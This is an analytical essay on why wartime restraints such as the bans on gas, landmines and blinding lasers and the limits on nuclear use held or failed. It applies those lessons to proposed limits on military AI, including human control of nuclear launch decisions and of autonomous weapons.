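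The well-known cases probably overrepresent restraints that survived an accident, because people tend to remember an accident that led to war as an attack. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* blew up in the harbour of Havana, which Spain then ruled, and about 260 men died. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, and the United States went to war with Spain in April. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a fire in the ship's coal bunker had probably caused the explosion, though the cause is still disputed. Many Americans had wanted war before the explosion, so the *Maine* fits the pattern of the London bombs. Secrecy biases the known cases somewhat in the other direction, since governments may have hidden accidents that did no lasting harm.

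Even if limits survived many accidents, that would be weak evidence that accidents are safe. If each accident had a 5 per cent chance of ending a limit, about half of all limits would survive 14 accidents.

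## What separates the restraints that held from those that failed?

Gas, city bombing, submarines and nuclear weapons are famous cases, so they may not be typical. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, the political scientist James Morrow (2009) looked for wider patterns by collecting evidence on how enemies treated each other in wars between states from 1900 to 1991. His evidence covers 48 wars, according to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*.

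### How well do enemies keep the laws of war?

Morrow and his assistants scored how each side in a pair of enemies treated the other on nine subjects, from poison gas to the treatment of prisoners. They rated how serious and how frequent the violations were, then combined the ratings into four levels of compliance. Of 947 cases, 41 per cent showed full compliance, with no reported violations. Another 32 per cent showed high compliance, with only minor or infrequent violations. In 21 per cent serious violations were frequent, and in 6 per cent the side more or less ignored the rules.

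Compliance varied widely by subject. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons, followed by those on ceasefires, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and civilians. Morrow left the ninth subject, declarations of war, out of this ranking. He explains the order by who can break each rule. Any soldier can shoot a prisoner, but soldiers can use gas only if their commanders issue it. Bombing and attacks at sea fall in between because they depend on pilots and ship captains. When individuals can easily break a rule, the enemy can't tell whether their government wanted the violation, and retaliation for stray acts can turn into a feud.

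The score for gas is probably too generous. When specialist histories did not mention a country using chemical or biological weapons, Morrow recorded full compliance, assuming that any country could have made them. Many of those countries had no gas, so their records are not evidence of restraint. The middling rank for bombing is also less reassuring than it looks, because in several cases that Morrow examined individually, the side with the clean record had few aircraft to bomb with.

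Enemies tended to behave alike. In 93 per cent of cases the two sides' compliance differed by no more than one level, and in just over half it was the same. Shared conditions, such as the intensity of the war, may explain some of this similarity, but Morrow still found strong reciprocity after allowing for intensity and other factors. Restraint by one side alone was rare. He found only seven cases in which a side deliberately kept treating enemy wounded humanely while the enemy committed frequent, serious violations.

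Violations also followed each other quickly. Once one side had broken a rule, there was nearly a five-in-six chance that the other would break it within five days, and a 95 per cent chance within a month. Some of the later violations may have been planned already rather than carried out in reprisal. Even so, a government seems to have little time to explain an accident. The United States took 11 days to admit its attack on the Soviet airfield in 1950.

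Morrow found little evidence that states regularly answered a violation on one subject by violating the rules on another, for example by bombing cities because the enemy had mistreated prisoners. That fits the Second World War, in which the limit on gas held even though the limits on bombing and submarines collapsed.

### Do treaties make any difference?

Morrow argues that treaties do restrain conduct in war, mainly by strengthening reciprocity. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each side's conduct followed the other's more closely. Democracies that had ratified also behaved better than democracies that had not, while ratification alone made little difference to how other governments behaved. In an earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow suggests that a democracy's ratification signals that it means to comply.

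The effect of ratification is hard to separate from the subject of the treaty. On the four subjects where individual soldiers have the least scope to break the rules, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of cases when both had ratified, and in 37 per cent when neither had. But no state had ratified a treaty on aerial bombing, so all the bombing cases are in the group where neither side had ratified.

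In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians. This was true even of democracies, and of wars in which both sides had accepted the treaties. States killed civilians when they expected it to help them win. They killed more in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, and wars fought for expansive aims such as conquest.

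The two results conflict less than they seem to. Valentino and colleagues counted only civilian deaths, and the treatment of civilians has the worst record in Morrow's data, while Morrow averaged over many subjects. A treaty could help prevent the use of gas in a war and still not protect villagers from an advancing army. Civilians are also poorly placed to retaliate.

Other researchers have looked for conditions in which the treaties do protect civilians. *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War* links lower civilian deaths to treaty ratification by a country's allies and trading partners, which might punish it for violations. *A Particular Difference* (2014) re-examines both data sets and argues that earlier work overlooked whether a European state was fighting a non-European one. Because the historical studies disagreed, Chilton ran a survey experiment, reported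 in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*. It gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same.

### What makes a weapon easier to limit?

Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times to the present. They conclude that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States want one when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. They can make it work if the limit is clear, their forces can obey it, each side can check that the other is complying, and few countries have to take part.

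A weapon's military value matters most. Governments have banned gas but kept their nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive, because nuclear weapons are worth more to them. Gas has some military value, since the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their breathing and vision. But most armies have decided that this benefit isn't worth the suffering and the likely retaliation.

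The framework's concept of horribleness is hard to define. Scharre and Lamberth admit they see no obvious reason to treat permanent blinding as worse than death, or poison as worse than many other ways of dying in war. Horror can't explain a ban if the ban is the only evidence that people find the weapon especially horrible.

Scharre and Lamberth built on lists by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both think a weapon's effectiveness is probably the most important factor. Watts also considers whether the weapon is new, widely deployed, socially or militarily disruptive, or notorious, and whether army doctors can treat the wounds it causes. Crootof looks only at bans, and her eight factors include whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether anything else can do the same job, how narrow and clear the ban is, and which countries sign it. Scharre and Lamberth add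 two factors that neither list includes, as they summarise it: whether soldiers can obey the rule in combat, and whether the enemy can check that they do. Both matter a great deal for bombers and submarines.

Scharre and Lamberth also think an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on its success. Their best example is Germany's sawback bayonet in the First World War, which had a serrated edge for cutting wood. Germany withdrew it without a treaty after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners who carried one. Morrow's results suggest that Scharre and Lamberth are too dismissive of law. If joint ratification strengthens reciprocity, a treaty can matter even when no court enforces it.

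Morrow writes in one place that the legal clarity of a violation has little effect on how strongly the other side responds, but in another that states respond more strongly to clear violations. He had few disputed violations to compare, and only ten where both sides had ratified the treaty. The case for clear lines therefore rests more on bargaining theory and individual histories than on his statistics.

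### How do states get around a red line?

A government that dislikes a red line can often get around it without openly defying it. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes crises as contests in which one side tries to take what it wants by fait accompli, leaving its opponent to decide whether to fight over it. The opponent sets red lines to prevent this. Altman argues that these lines are vulnerable if they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

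An arbitrary line has no landmark, so nothing distinguishes a small step across it from a small step short of it. With an imprecise line, such as Obama's warning to Syria, nobody knows how much is too much. An incomplete line leaves another route to the same result. The 1899 ban on gas projectiles, for example, didn't cover the cylinders from which Germany released gas. An unverifiable line allows cheating that the other side can't detect or prove. The Soviet Union hoped to exploit this when it dressed its pilots in Chinese uniforms.

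Even a clear line may protect less than the side that drew it hoped, because an opponent can work around it without crossing it. During the Berlin blockade, each side did this to the other's line against the use of force. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin but did not attack the Western garrisons there. The United States and Britain did not attack the roadblocks, but supplied the city by air. The Soviet Union could have stopped the flights only by shooting at the aircraft, which it did not do.

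Altman and Miller apply the same reasoning to countries that want nuclear weapons. Outsiders can threaten to punish a country for enriching uranium, building a bomb or testing one, but each of these red lines has weaknesses. If the red line is testing, for instance, a country can build a bomb without crossing the line.

Stating a line clearly is therefore not enough on its own. A presentation of this research, NSI (2018), describes a clear declared policy as "no panacea" and recommends tripwires in many cases. A tripwire is a small force, like the garrisons in West Berlin, that an attacker would have to fight and whose losses would bring the country that sent it into the war. The whole approach assumes that both sides are reluctant to use force first, but a review in South Asian Voices objects that India and Pakistan use force when they see an opportunity.

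### Landmines and blinding lasers

Competitive pressure can lead states to abandon a restraint before they are at war themselves. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines completely, including making and storing them. Russia never joined, and it laid mines across large parts of Ukraine after its invasion. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the convention. They argued that the threat from Russia had grown and that their armies needed every available means of defence. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the convention.

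Scharre and Lamberth had counted the landmine ban among the complete, simple prohibitions that succeeded. The ban was just as simple in 2025, but keeping it had become riskier for countries that feared an invasion, and they got nothing from Russia in return. They also had a reason to withdraw quickly, because under the convention a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. Ukraine was already at war, so it announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the convention does not provide for.

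The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has held. It covers laser weapons specifically designed "to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". Lamberth and Scharre point out that it defines these weapons by their purpose rather than by laser power, so it did not become obsolete as lasers improved. It also permits "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, so an army can still use light to disable an enemy for a while.

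The careful wording probably helped, but the laser ban has faced little pressure, because no country has believed that its survival depended on permanently blinding enemy soldiers. If one did, the ban might be no stronger than the ban on mines.

### The price of being inspected

Governments often refuse inspections even when they have nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who can tell whether a base contains banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

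Their model has two requirements. Let t be the chance that monitoring reveals cheating. To deter cheating, t must be at least some level a. But if t rises above another level, b, the inspecting side learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. A deal that needs inspections is possible only if

a ≤ b.

In the model, an agreement needs a higher chance of detecting cheating when a country could build the banned weapon quickly or would gain a lot from having it. If spies and satellites already provide that chance, the two sides don't need inspections. Countries can accept less inspection when the weapon is kept near other secrets, which inspectors might also see. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting the weapon.

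Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings confirm that he and his officials worried about this. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

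The same trade-off helps to explain which weapons governments limited between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, usually where spies could see them, so the naval treaties could limit them without inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories could switch from civilian to military production. Limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared these would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen.

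Better procedures can sometimes allow inspectors to check compliance without exposing military secrets. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections. At one missile factory, the United States used a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones.

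Coe and Vaynman probably overstate how much the trade-off explains. A government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can claim that inspections would endanger its secrets. In 1987, Soviet leaders concluded that their military had been using secrecy partly to hide waste and incompetence.

### Six tests for a limit

Together, the theory, the histories and these comparisons suggest six tests for whether a limit is likely to hold.

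- Clear in kind: "no gas" lasted throughout the Second World War between the great powers, while "military targets only" lost its meaning once raids hit towns.
- Cheap enough to keep: five states left the landmine ban when they decided that they needed mines, but no army has needed blinding lasers.
- Backed by reciprocity: Japan used gas against China, which could not reply in kind, and forbade it in Indochina, probably because Western powers could.
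- Practicable: British crews who could rarely get within five miles of a factory at night could not obey a rule about which buildings to hit.
- Visible when crossed: the naval powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but reached no agreement on aircraft.
- Repairable after an accident: India and Pakistan stayed at peace after the stray missile of 2022, whereas Germany's false denial over the *Athenia* helped to destroy the submarine rules.

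| Test | Gas between the great powers, 1939–45 | City bombing, 1939–40 | Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1939–40 | Nuclear use since 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear in kind | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Cheap enough to keep | Mostly | No | Not for Germany | So far |
| Backed by reciprocity | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Between nuclear powers |
| Practicable | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Visible when crossed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
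| Repairable after an accident | Probably | No | No | Unknown |
| Result | Held | Collapsed within a year | Collapsed within months | Has held |

The two factors that best match which restraints held are how little military advantage a state gave up by complying and how practical compliance was. The visibility of violations matches almost as well. Clarity alone was not enough, since the submarine rules were fairly clear and failed first. Reciprocity alone was not enough either, since Britain and Germany could each expect retaliation for bombing cities and bombed them anyway.

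Four cases can't support much more than that. A useless test, scored by tossing a coin for each case, would match all four results one time in 16. With six such tests, the chance that at least one would match all four is about a third. The causes also tend to occur together. A rule that submarine crews could not follow without risking their lives was, for the same reason, a serious disadvantage to the side that kept it, so we can't tell from these cases which problem mattered more.

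Hindsight makes the fit look even better. When nobody has broken a limit, it is easy to conclude that keeping it required little sacrifice, and the nuclear column depends partly on that reasoning. In 1936, when Britain and Germany had just reaffirmed the submarine rules, a fair-minded observer might have scored those rules much higher. People can at least score the proposed AI red lines before knowing whether they will hold.

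### How AI differs from the weapons of the past

"No AI" is a much less useful limit than "no gas". People disagree about what counts as AI, and armies use it for maintenance, logistics and image analysis as well as for weapons. Scharre and Lamberth compare a complete ban to a late-nineteenth-century promise to fight without industrial technology. Governments then could not have kept such a promise, but they did ban exploding bullets. A workable AI limit would have to specify a particular use or system, and negotiators would have to create a conspicuous boundary where the technology lacks one.

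Software is also hard to see. A spy could count the battleships in a dockyard, but two computers can look identical while running different programs. Lamberth and Scharre suggest intrusive inspections, rules about the visible features of AI-enabled weapons, or restrictions on computing hardware. Inspections would face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an inspector who examines a military AI system closely may learn how to copy or defeat it.

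Private companies hold much of the AI technology, and some set their own limits. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that he would draw the same red lines as its rival Anthropic had in its dispute with the Pentagon, ruling out mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). If only one supplier refuses, a government can turn to another, so a company's limit depends on its competitors much as a state's limit depends on its rivals. But a company can't retaliate against a foreign army, and an agreement between governments would not by itself bind every firm that has the technology.

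An AI system might also cross a line that nobody chose to cross. Lost pilots and nervous submarine captains have caused similar problems, but governments could at least question them. Developers may not know why an AI system acted as it did, so an honest government could struggle to explain the incident convincingly. Every copy of the system may also have the same fault, and several identical errors in one night would look much more like an attack than a single stray missile would. In Morrow's terms, AI could turn a rule that only governments can break, like the one on gas, into one that can fail without an order from above, like the rules on prisoners.

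All this makes nuclear weapons a doubtful model for AI. An article in War on the Rocks argues that arms control offers useful ways to think about verification, but that the strategic situation may be different. Some nuclear agreements rested on parity and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. A country that believes winning an AI race would give it a lasting monopoly has much less reason to hold back. Restraint in the repeated game depends on later rounds in which the victim can retaliate, and a permanent victory would end those rounds.

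The practical differences are just as large. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while a forbidden use of AI might look like ordinary software at work. Bombs require rare materials and large facilities, but copying a program is easy. After Hiroshima, everyone also knew what governments were trying to prevent. And states kept their nuclear weapons but didn't use them, so the nuclear record is a poor guide to whether they would agree not to build something.

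Hostility between the great powers is a weaker objection. States have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to another War on the Rocks article. The nuclear record is also directly relevant to AI in nuclear command, where both sides would still have good reason to fear nuclear retaliation.

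## Could a rule that humans decide on nuclear use and major strikes hold?

A rule that people decide whether to launch nuclear weapons could probably hold, because leaders want to keep that decision anyway. A rule about "major" military operations is much weaker, since nobody has settled what counts as major. Even the nuclear rule has a gap, because a president can make the final decision based on a warning, an analysis and a list of options that all came from machines.

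### What have governments actually agreed?

The firmest commitment dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called the affirmation the first such statement by the two countries. The sentence in the readout appears in a passage about AI but doesn't mention AI, so it should cover any automatic system, however simple.

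The meeting between Trump and Xi in Washington on 24 September 2026 produced broader wording than the Lima agreement but a weaker commitment. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi tells Trump that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reads this as an echo of the Lima agreement. But the ministry presents the sentence as Xi's view, not as something Trump accepted, and it concerns all AI rather than nuclear weapons in particular. The passages of the American fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) are about a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan notes that neither includes enforcement or verification.

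The two governments gave different accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying again that AI should always remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions and quotes nothing from Trump about AI. A day later, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a much more specific understanding on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him using "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.

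Bessent gave three versions of the understanding, each with a different meaning. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover everything down to a single shot. He also said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which leaves out minor ones. The third version was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which a government could satisfy by having one person approve the start of a campaign that software then ran. The first and third versions also require only that humans be "involved" in a decision, which is less than controlling it.

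No joint text records any of these versions. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but China has not publicly committed to what he described, and officers on both sides have no wording to base plans on. Only the Lima sentence appears in both governments' accounts.

#### The other nuclear powers, and American law

Britain, France and the United States had made a wider promise in 2022. In a joint paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they committed to keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Britain separately promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, invited China and Russia to make similar statements, and China did so in Lima six months later. Russia's published doctrine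 reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president, but by 2025 Russia had made no comparable promise about AI.

In December 2024 the US Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. This policy is weaker than a prohibition. A 2023 bill would have denied funds for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

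### Where could AI enter nuclear command?

Nuclear command consists of the sensors, people and communications a government uses to detect an attack, decide what to do and send its orders. AI could do some of the work at every step.

| Step | What AI could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and warning | Pick out missile launches in satellite and radar data | Judge whether an alarm is real |
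| Analysis | Combine reports and estimate the enemy's intentions | Decide whether to believe the estimate |
| Options | Match weapons to targets and rank possible responses | Choose from the list |
| Transmission | Find a route for orders through a damaged network | Give the order and act on it |
| Launch | Fire without a further order | Nothing |

Launch is a clear stopping place because a person either gives the order or does not, but the earlier steps have no clear boundary. A program that removes noise from a radar signal has to classify some signals as noise. With small changes it can flag suspicious signals, then estimate how likely an attack is, then recommend a response. Each change looks like a modest technical improvement, and no single change marks the point where the machine has taken over. Lora Saalman of SIPRI wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China agreed on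 the principle but showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

The best-known false alarm of the Cold War shows why the early steps matter. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alert. Petrov could doubt the satellites because he had information from other sources.

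Some invented numbers show how much that independence is worth. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000. The satellites detect 99 per cent of real attacks, and on one quiet night in 10,000 they raise a false alarm. When they do raise an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is

(0.00001 × 0.99)/(0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09.

Now suppose a radar also detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, for reasons unrelated to the satellites. If the radar confirms the attack, the chance that it is real rises from 9 to 91 per cent. If the radar shows nothing, as in Petrov's case, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. This is why American warning officers look for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor.

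An AI system that processed both streams of data could remove this protection without anyone noticing. If the satellite alarm led it to interpret faint radar echoes as missiles, the radar would seem to confirm the attack but would add no information. The real probability of an attack would still be 9 per cent, but the president would believe it was 91 per cent. If the president ordered a launch because of this belief, the order would still meet the Lima sentence's requirement for a human decision.

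Keeping AI out of the early steps altogether isn't obviously safer, though. Better software might have recognised that sunlight caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983, and faster analysis could give a leader a few more minutes to think. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, wanted AI to help leaders make sense of more data, but said it must never make the decisions.

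The British, French and American promise of 2022 does cover these steps, because it applies to actions critical to "informing" a decision. But each government can decide for itself which actions are critical, so the promise is vague about the more likely danger. The Lima sentence is clearer but doesn't cover that danger.

### How close did the Soviet Union come to automatic launch?

The Soviet Union faced the strongest reason to automate, the fear of an attack that kills the leaders before they can order a response. From late 1983 the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet leaders feared could reach Moscow within minutes. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system, which they called the Dead Hand, but rejected it and built a semi-automatic one called Perimeter, which went into service in 1985.

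The journalist David Hoffman describes how the system worked in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on interviews with people who had built and run it. In a crisis, the leadership could switch it on. Its sensors then monitored Soviet territory for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, and it checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

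Even a government that acutely feared a decapitation strike kept people in the final step, which is good evidence that leaders dislike handing over this decision. But the officers in the bunker would have been a weak check on the system. They would have been cut off from everyone, with little to go on except the system's own indicators. In theory they could have refused to fire, but they had almost no way to discover a mistake.

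Automation may sometimes be the safer choice. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true.

A government that built the same system without the officers could still claim that a human had decided, because a leader had switched it on. The Lima wording doesn't clearly rule out such a system, since it doesn't specify when the decision must be made. The American principle of positive human actions in carrying out an order is better on this point, because it requires a person to act at the time of launch.

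### Would governments keep the rule?

Governments give up very little by following the rule in normal times. A leader who automated the launch decision would lose the most important power of the office and risk a software error destroying the country. The rule is also practical because the nuclear powers already have procedures that require people to give and carry out the order. As with no-first-use pledges, governments have found it easiest to promise what they already intended to do.

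Rivals, however, can't see whether a state is keeping humans in charge of these decisions. Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, became widely known in the West only in 1993, about eight years after it went into service, and Western writers have disagreed since then about how automatic it was. Inspectors would need access to the nuclear command network, the most secret network a state has, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security would be extreme.

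The condition for restraint in the repeated game, dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), helps show when this invisibility matters. If nobody ever discovers a breach, the delay k is infinite and dᵏ is practically zero. But a leader who would rather keep the launch decision than automate it gets less from a breach (T) than from restraint (R), so the right-hand side is negative and the condition holds even if a breach would stay secret forever. If T rises above R and breaches stay secret, the condition fails however patient the leader is. The rule therefore depends on each government continuing to want it for its own reasons, and rivals can do little to enforce it.

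The fear of decapitation that led to Perimeter could raise T, and so could shorter warning times. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, but one from a submarine near the coast may take ten or fifteen minutes. In 2019 the American defence writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *War on the Rocks* that warning times were becoming so short that the United States might need an AI-based "dead hand" of its own.

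Governments can respond to the same fears without giving the decision to a machine. Submarines hidden at sea would survive an attack on the capital and could retaliate later, so a country with them doesn't need to decide within minutes. Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if the government has been destroyed. President Eisenhower authorised some of his commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. These arrangements also carry risks, but they still require a person to act.

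Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that states with small nuclear forces, which an enemy might destroy in one attack, have the most reason to automate. North Korea is one such state. A law it passed in 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law does not make clear whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch the strike. A leader who distrusts those officers might prefer a machine because it could not refuse the way Petrov in effect did.

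If one state broke the rule, others would not necessarily follow. Britain would have wanted to use gas if Germany had, but the United States would gain nothing by automating its own launches if North Korea did. The rule therefore depends little on reciprocity. Its main weakness is that a breach could be hard to repair. India could apologise for the missile that landed in Pakistan because it carried no warhead, but an apology after an accidental nuclear launch would probably come too late to prevent retaliation.

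### Two related lines

Bessent's red line on major operations and a red line against attacks on nuclear command networks both extend the rule that humans decide on nuclear launch. The six tests give quite different results for these three rules.

| Test | People decide on nuclear launch | No AI-run "major military operations" | No interference with nuclear command networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear in kind | At launch, but not before | No | Mostly, if the ban is complete |
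| Cheap enough to keep | Yes, unless leaders fear decapitation | Less so as war speeds up | Yes in peace, less so in war |
| Backed by reciprocity | Little, and it needs little | Weakly | Strongly |
| Practicable | Yes | Depends on the definition | Hard where networks are shared |
| Visible when crossed | No | Rarely | Partly |
| Repairable after an accident | No | Sometimes | Only if there is time to explain |

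#### "Major military operations"

The word "major" is vague in the same way as "some gas". A threshold could depend on the number of targets, the expected deaths, the size of the force or the importance of what it attacks. Many small automated actions could also add up to a major operation that nobody had decided to launch. Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns in AsiaOne's report that automated exchanges in cyberspace could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. One country's defensive system might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack.

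Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible for nuclear launch, where leaders gain nothing they want by deciding faster, but not for conventional war. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. If software can propose targets faster than officers can examine them, the side that insists on examining them carefully will attack fewer targets. An army under pressure could keep an officer formally involved but reduce the job to pressing a button. Human control of individual weapons raises the same problem.

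The two governments could agree to a narrower rule that only a person may order the first attack on the other country's forces or territory. This line would be easier to recognise because peace and war differ in kind. Leaders also have almost as much reason to keep this decision for themselves as they do the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule would not cover how AI is used once fighting has begun.

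#### Interfering with nuclear command

Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to AsiaOne, Sisson wants only humans to be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes barring AI from independently attacking nuclear command systems or deciding on nuclear use. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

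A drawback of both versions is that they would still allow a person to order such an attack. A government whose warning system failed in a crisis could not tell whether an officer or a program had started the attack, and might have only minutes to respond. As Sisson points out, an autonomous system might also have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or come under someone else's control. A complete ban on interfering with the other side's nuclear command, whether by people or machines, would be a better focal point because the victim would not have to work out who had made the decision.

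Reciprocity would strongly support such a ban, because each government has its own network to lose. The United States and Russia have already hinted at this limit. In 2018 the United States included attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead it to consider a nuclear response, and Russia's 2020 doctrine contained a similar condition. The ban would also make the rule on launch easier to keep, since a government that expects its communications to survive has less reason to build a system like Perimeter.

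Shared networks are the main obstacle. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, has shown that some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In a conventional war, an enemy would have good reason to attack them, and the victim might think a nuclear strike was coming. Spying adds to the risk of misunderstanding. Intelligence services want to enter a rival's command network to learn whether the rival is preparing to attack, and the same access could later allow them to disable the network. Governments are unlikely to give up this spying, and a victim who finds an intruder can't be sure whether the intruder came to spy or to disable the network.

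The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with part of this problem in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. This gave a government that found a fault in its warning system a reason to ask about it before assuming an attack, though the agreement did not forbid interference or require either side to prove who was responsible. The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents could carry similar notifications.

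## Could a ban on autonomous weapons hold?

A ban on every weapon that chooses its own targets probably could not hold. Warships have carried such guns since the 1980s, radio jamming gives armies a growing reason to want more of these weapons, and the victim of an attack usually can't tell whether a person or a program picked the target. Narrower rules are more likely to hold, especially limits on where such weapons may operate and whether they may target people.

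### Where in an attack does a person decide?

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, finds and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, lately in a group of governmental experts (GGE) on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening during those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set the parameters for its targets beforehand.

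Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy tanks on a road. Before launch, an officer chooses the stretch of road, the type of target and the length of the flight. The drone searches the road with its camera and identifies three shapes as tanks and others as lorries. It selects one of the tanks, dives and explodes. A rule on human control could require a person to be involved at any of these points.

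| What a person must do | What the drone does alone | If jamming cuts the radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the strike just before it happens | Searches, identifies and suggests a target | It cannot attack |
| Pick the particular tank | Follows that tank and hits it | It can finish the attack |
| Watch, and stop any mistake | Everything, unless somebody intervenes | Nobody can stop it |
| Choose the road, the type of target and the time | Everything after launch | It carries on as planned |

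"Meaningful human control" could describe any of these arrangements. Official wording is no more exact, so two governments could accept the same phrase and build quite different weapons. The working draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

In September 2026 the experts agreed on a definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The definition covers a weapon if soldiers name only a category of target and the system decides which objects belong to it, but not if they have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

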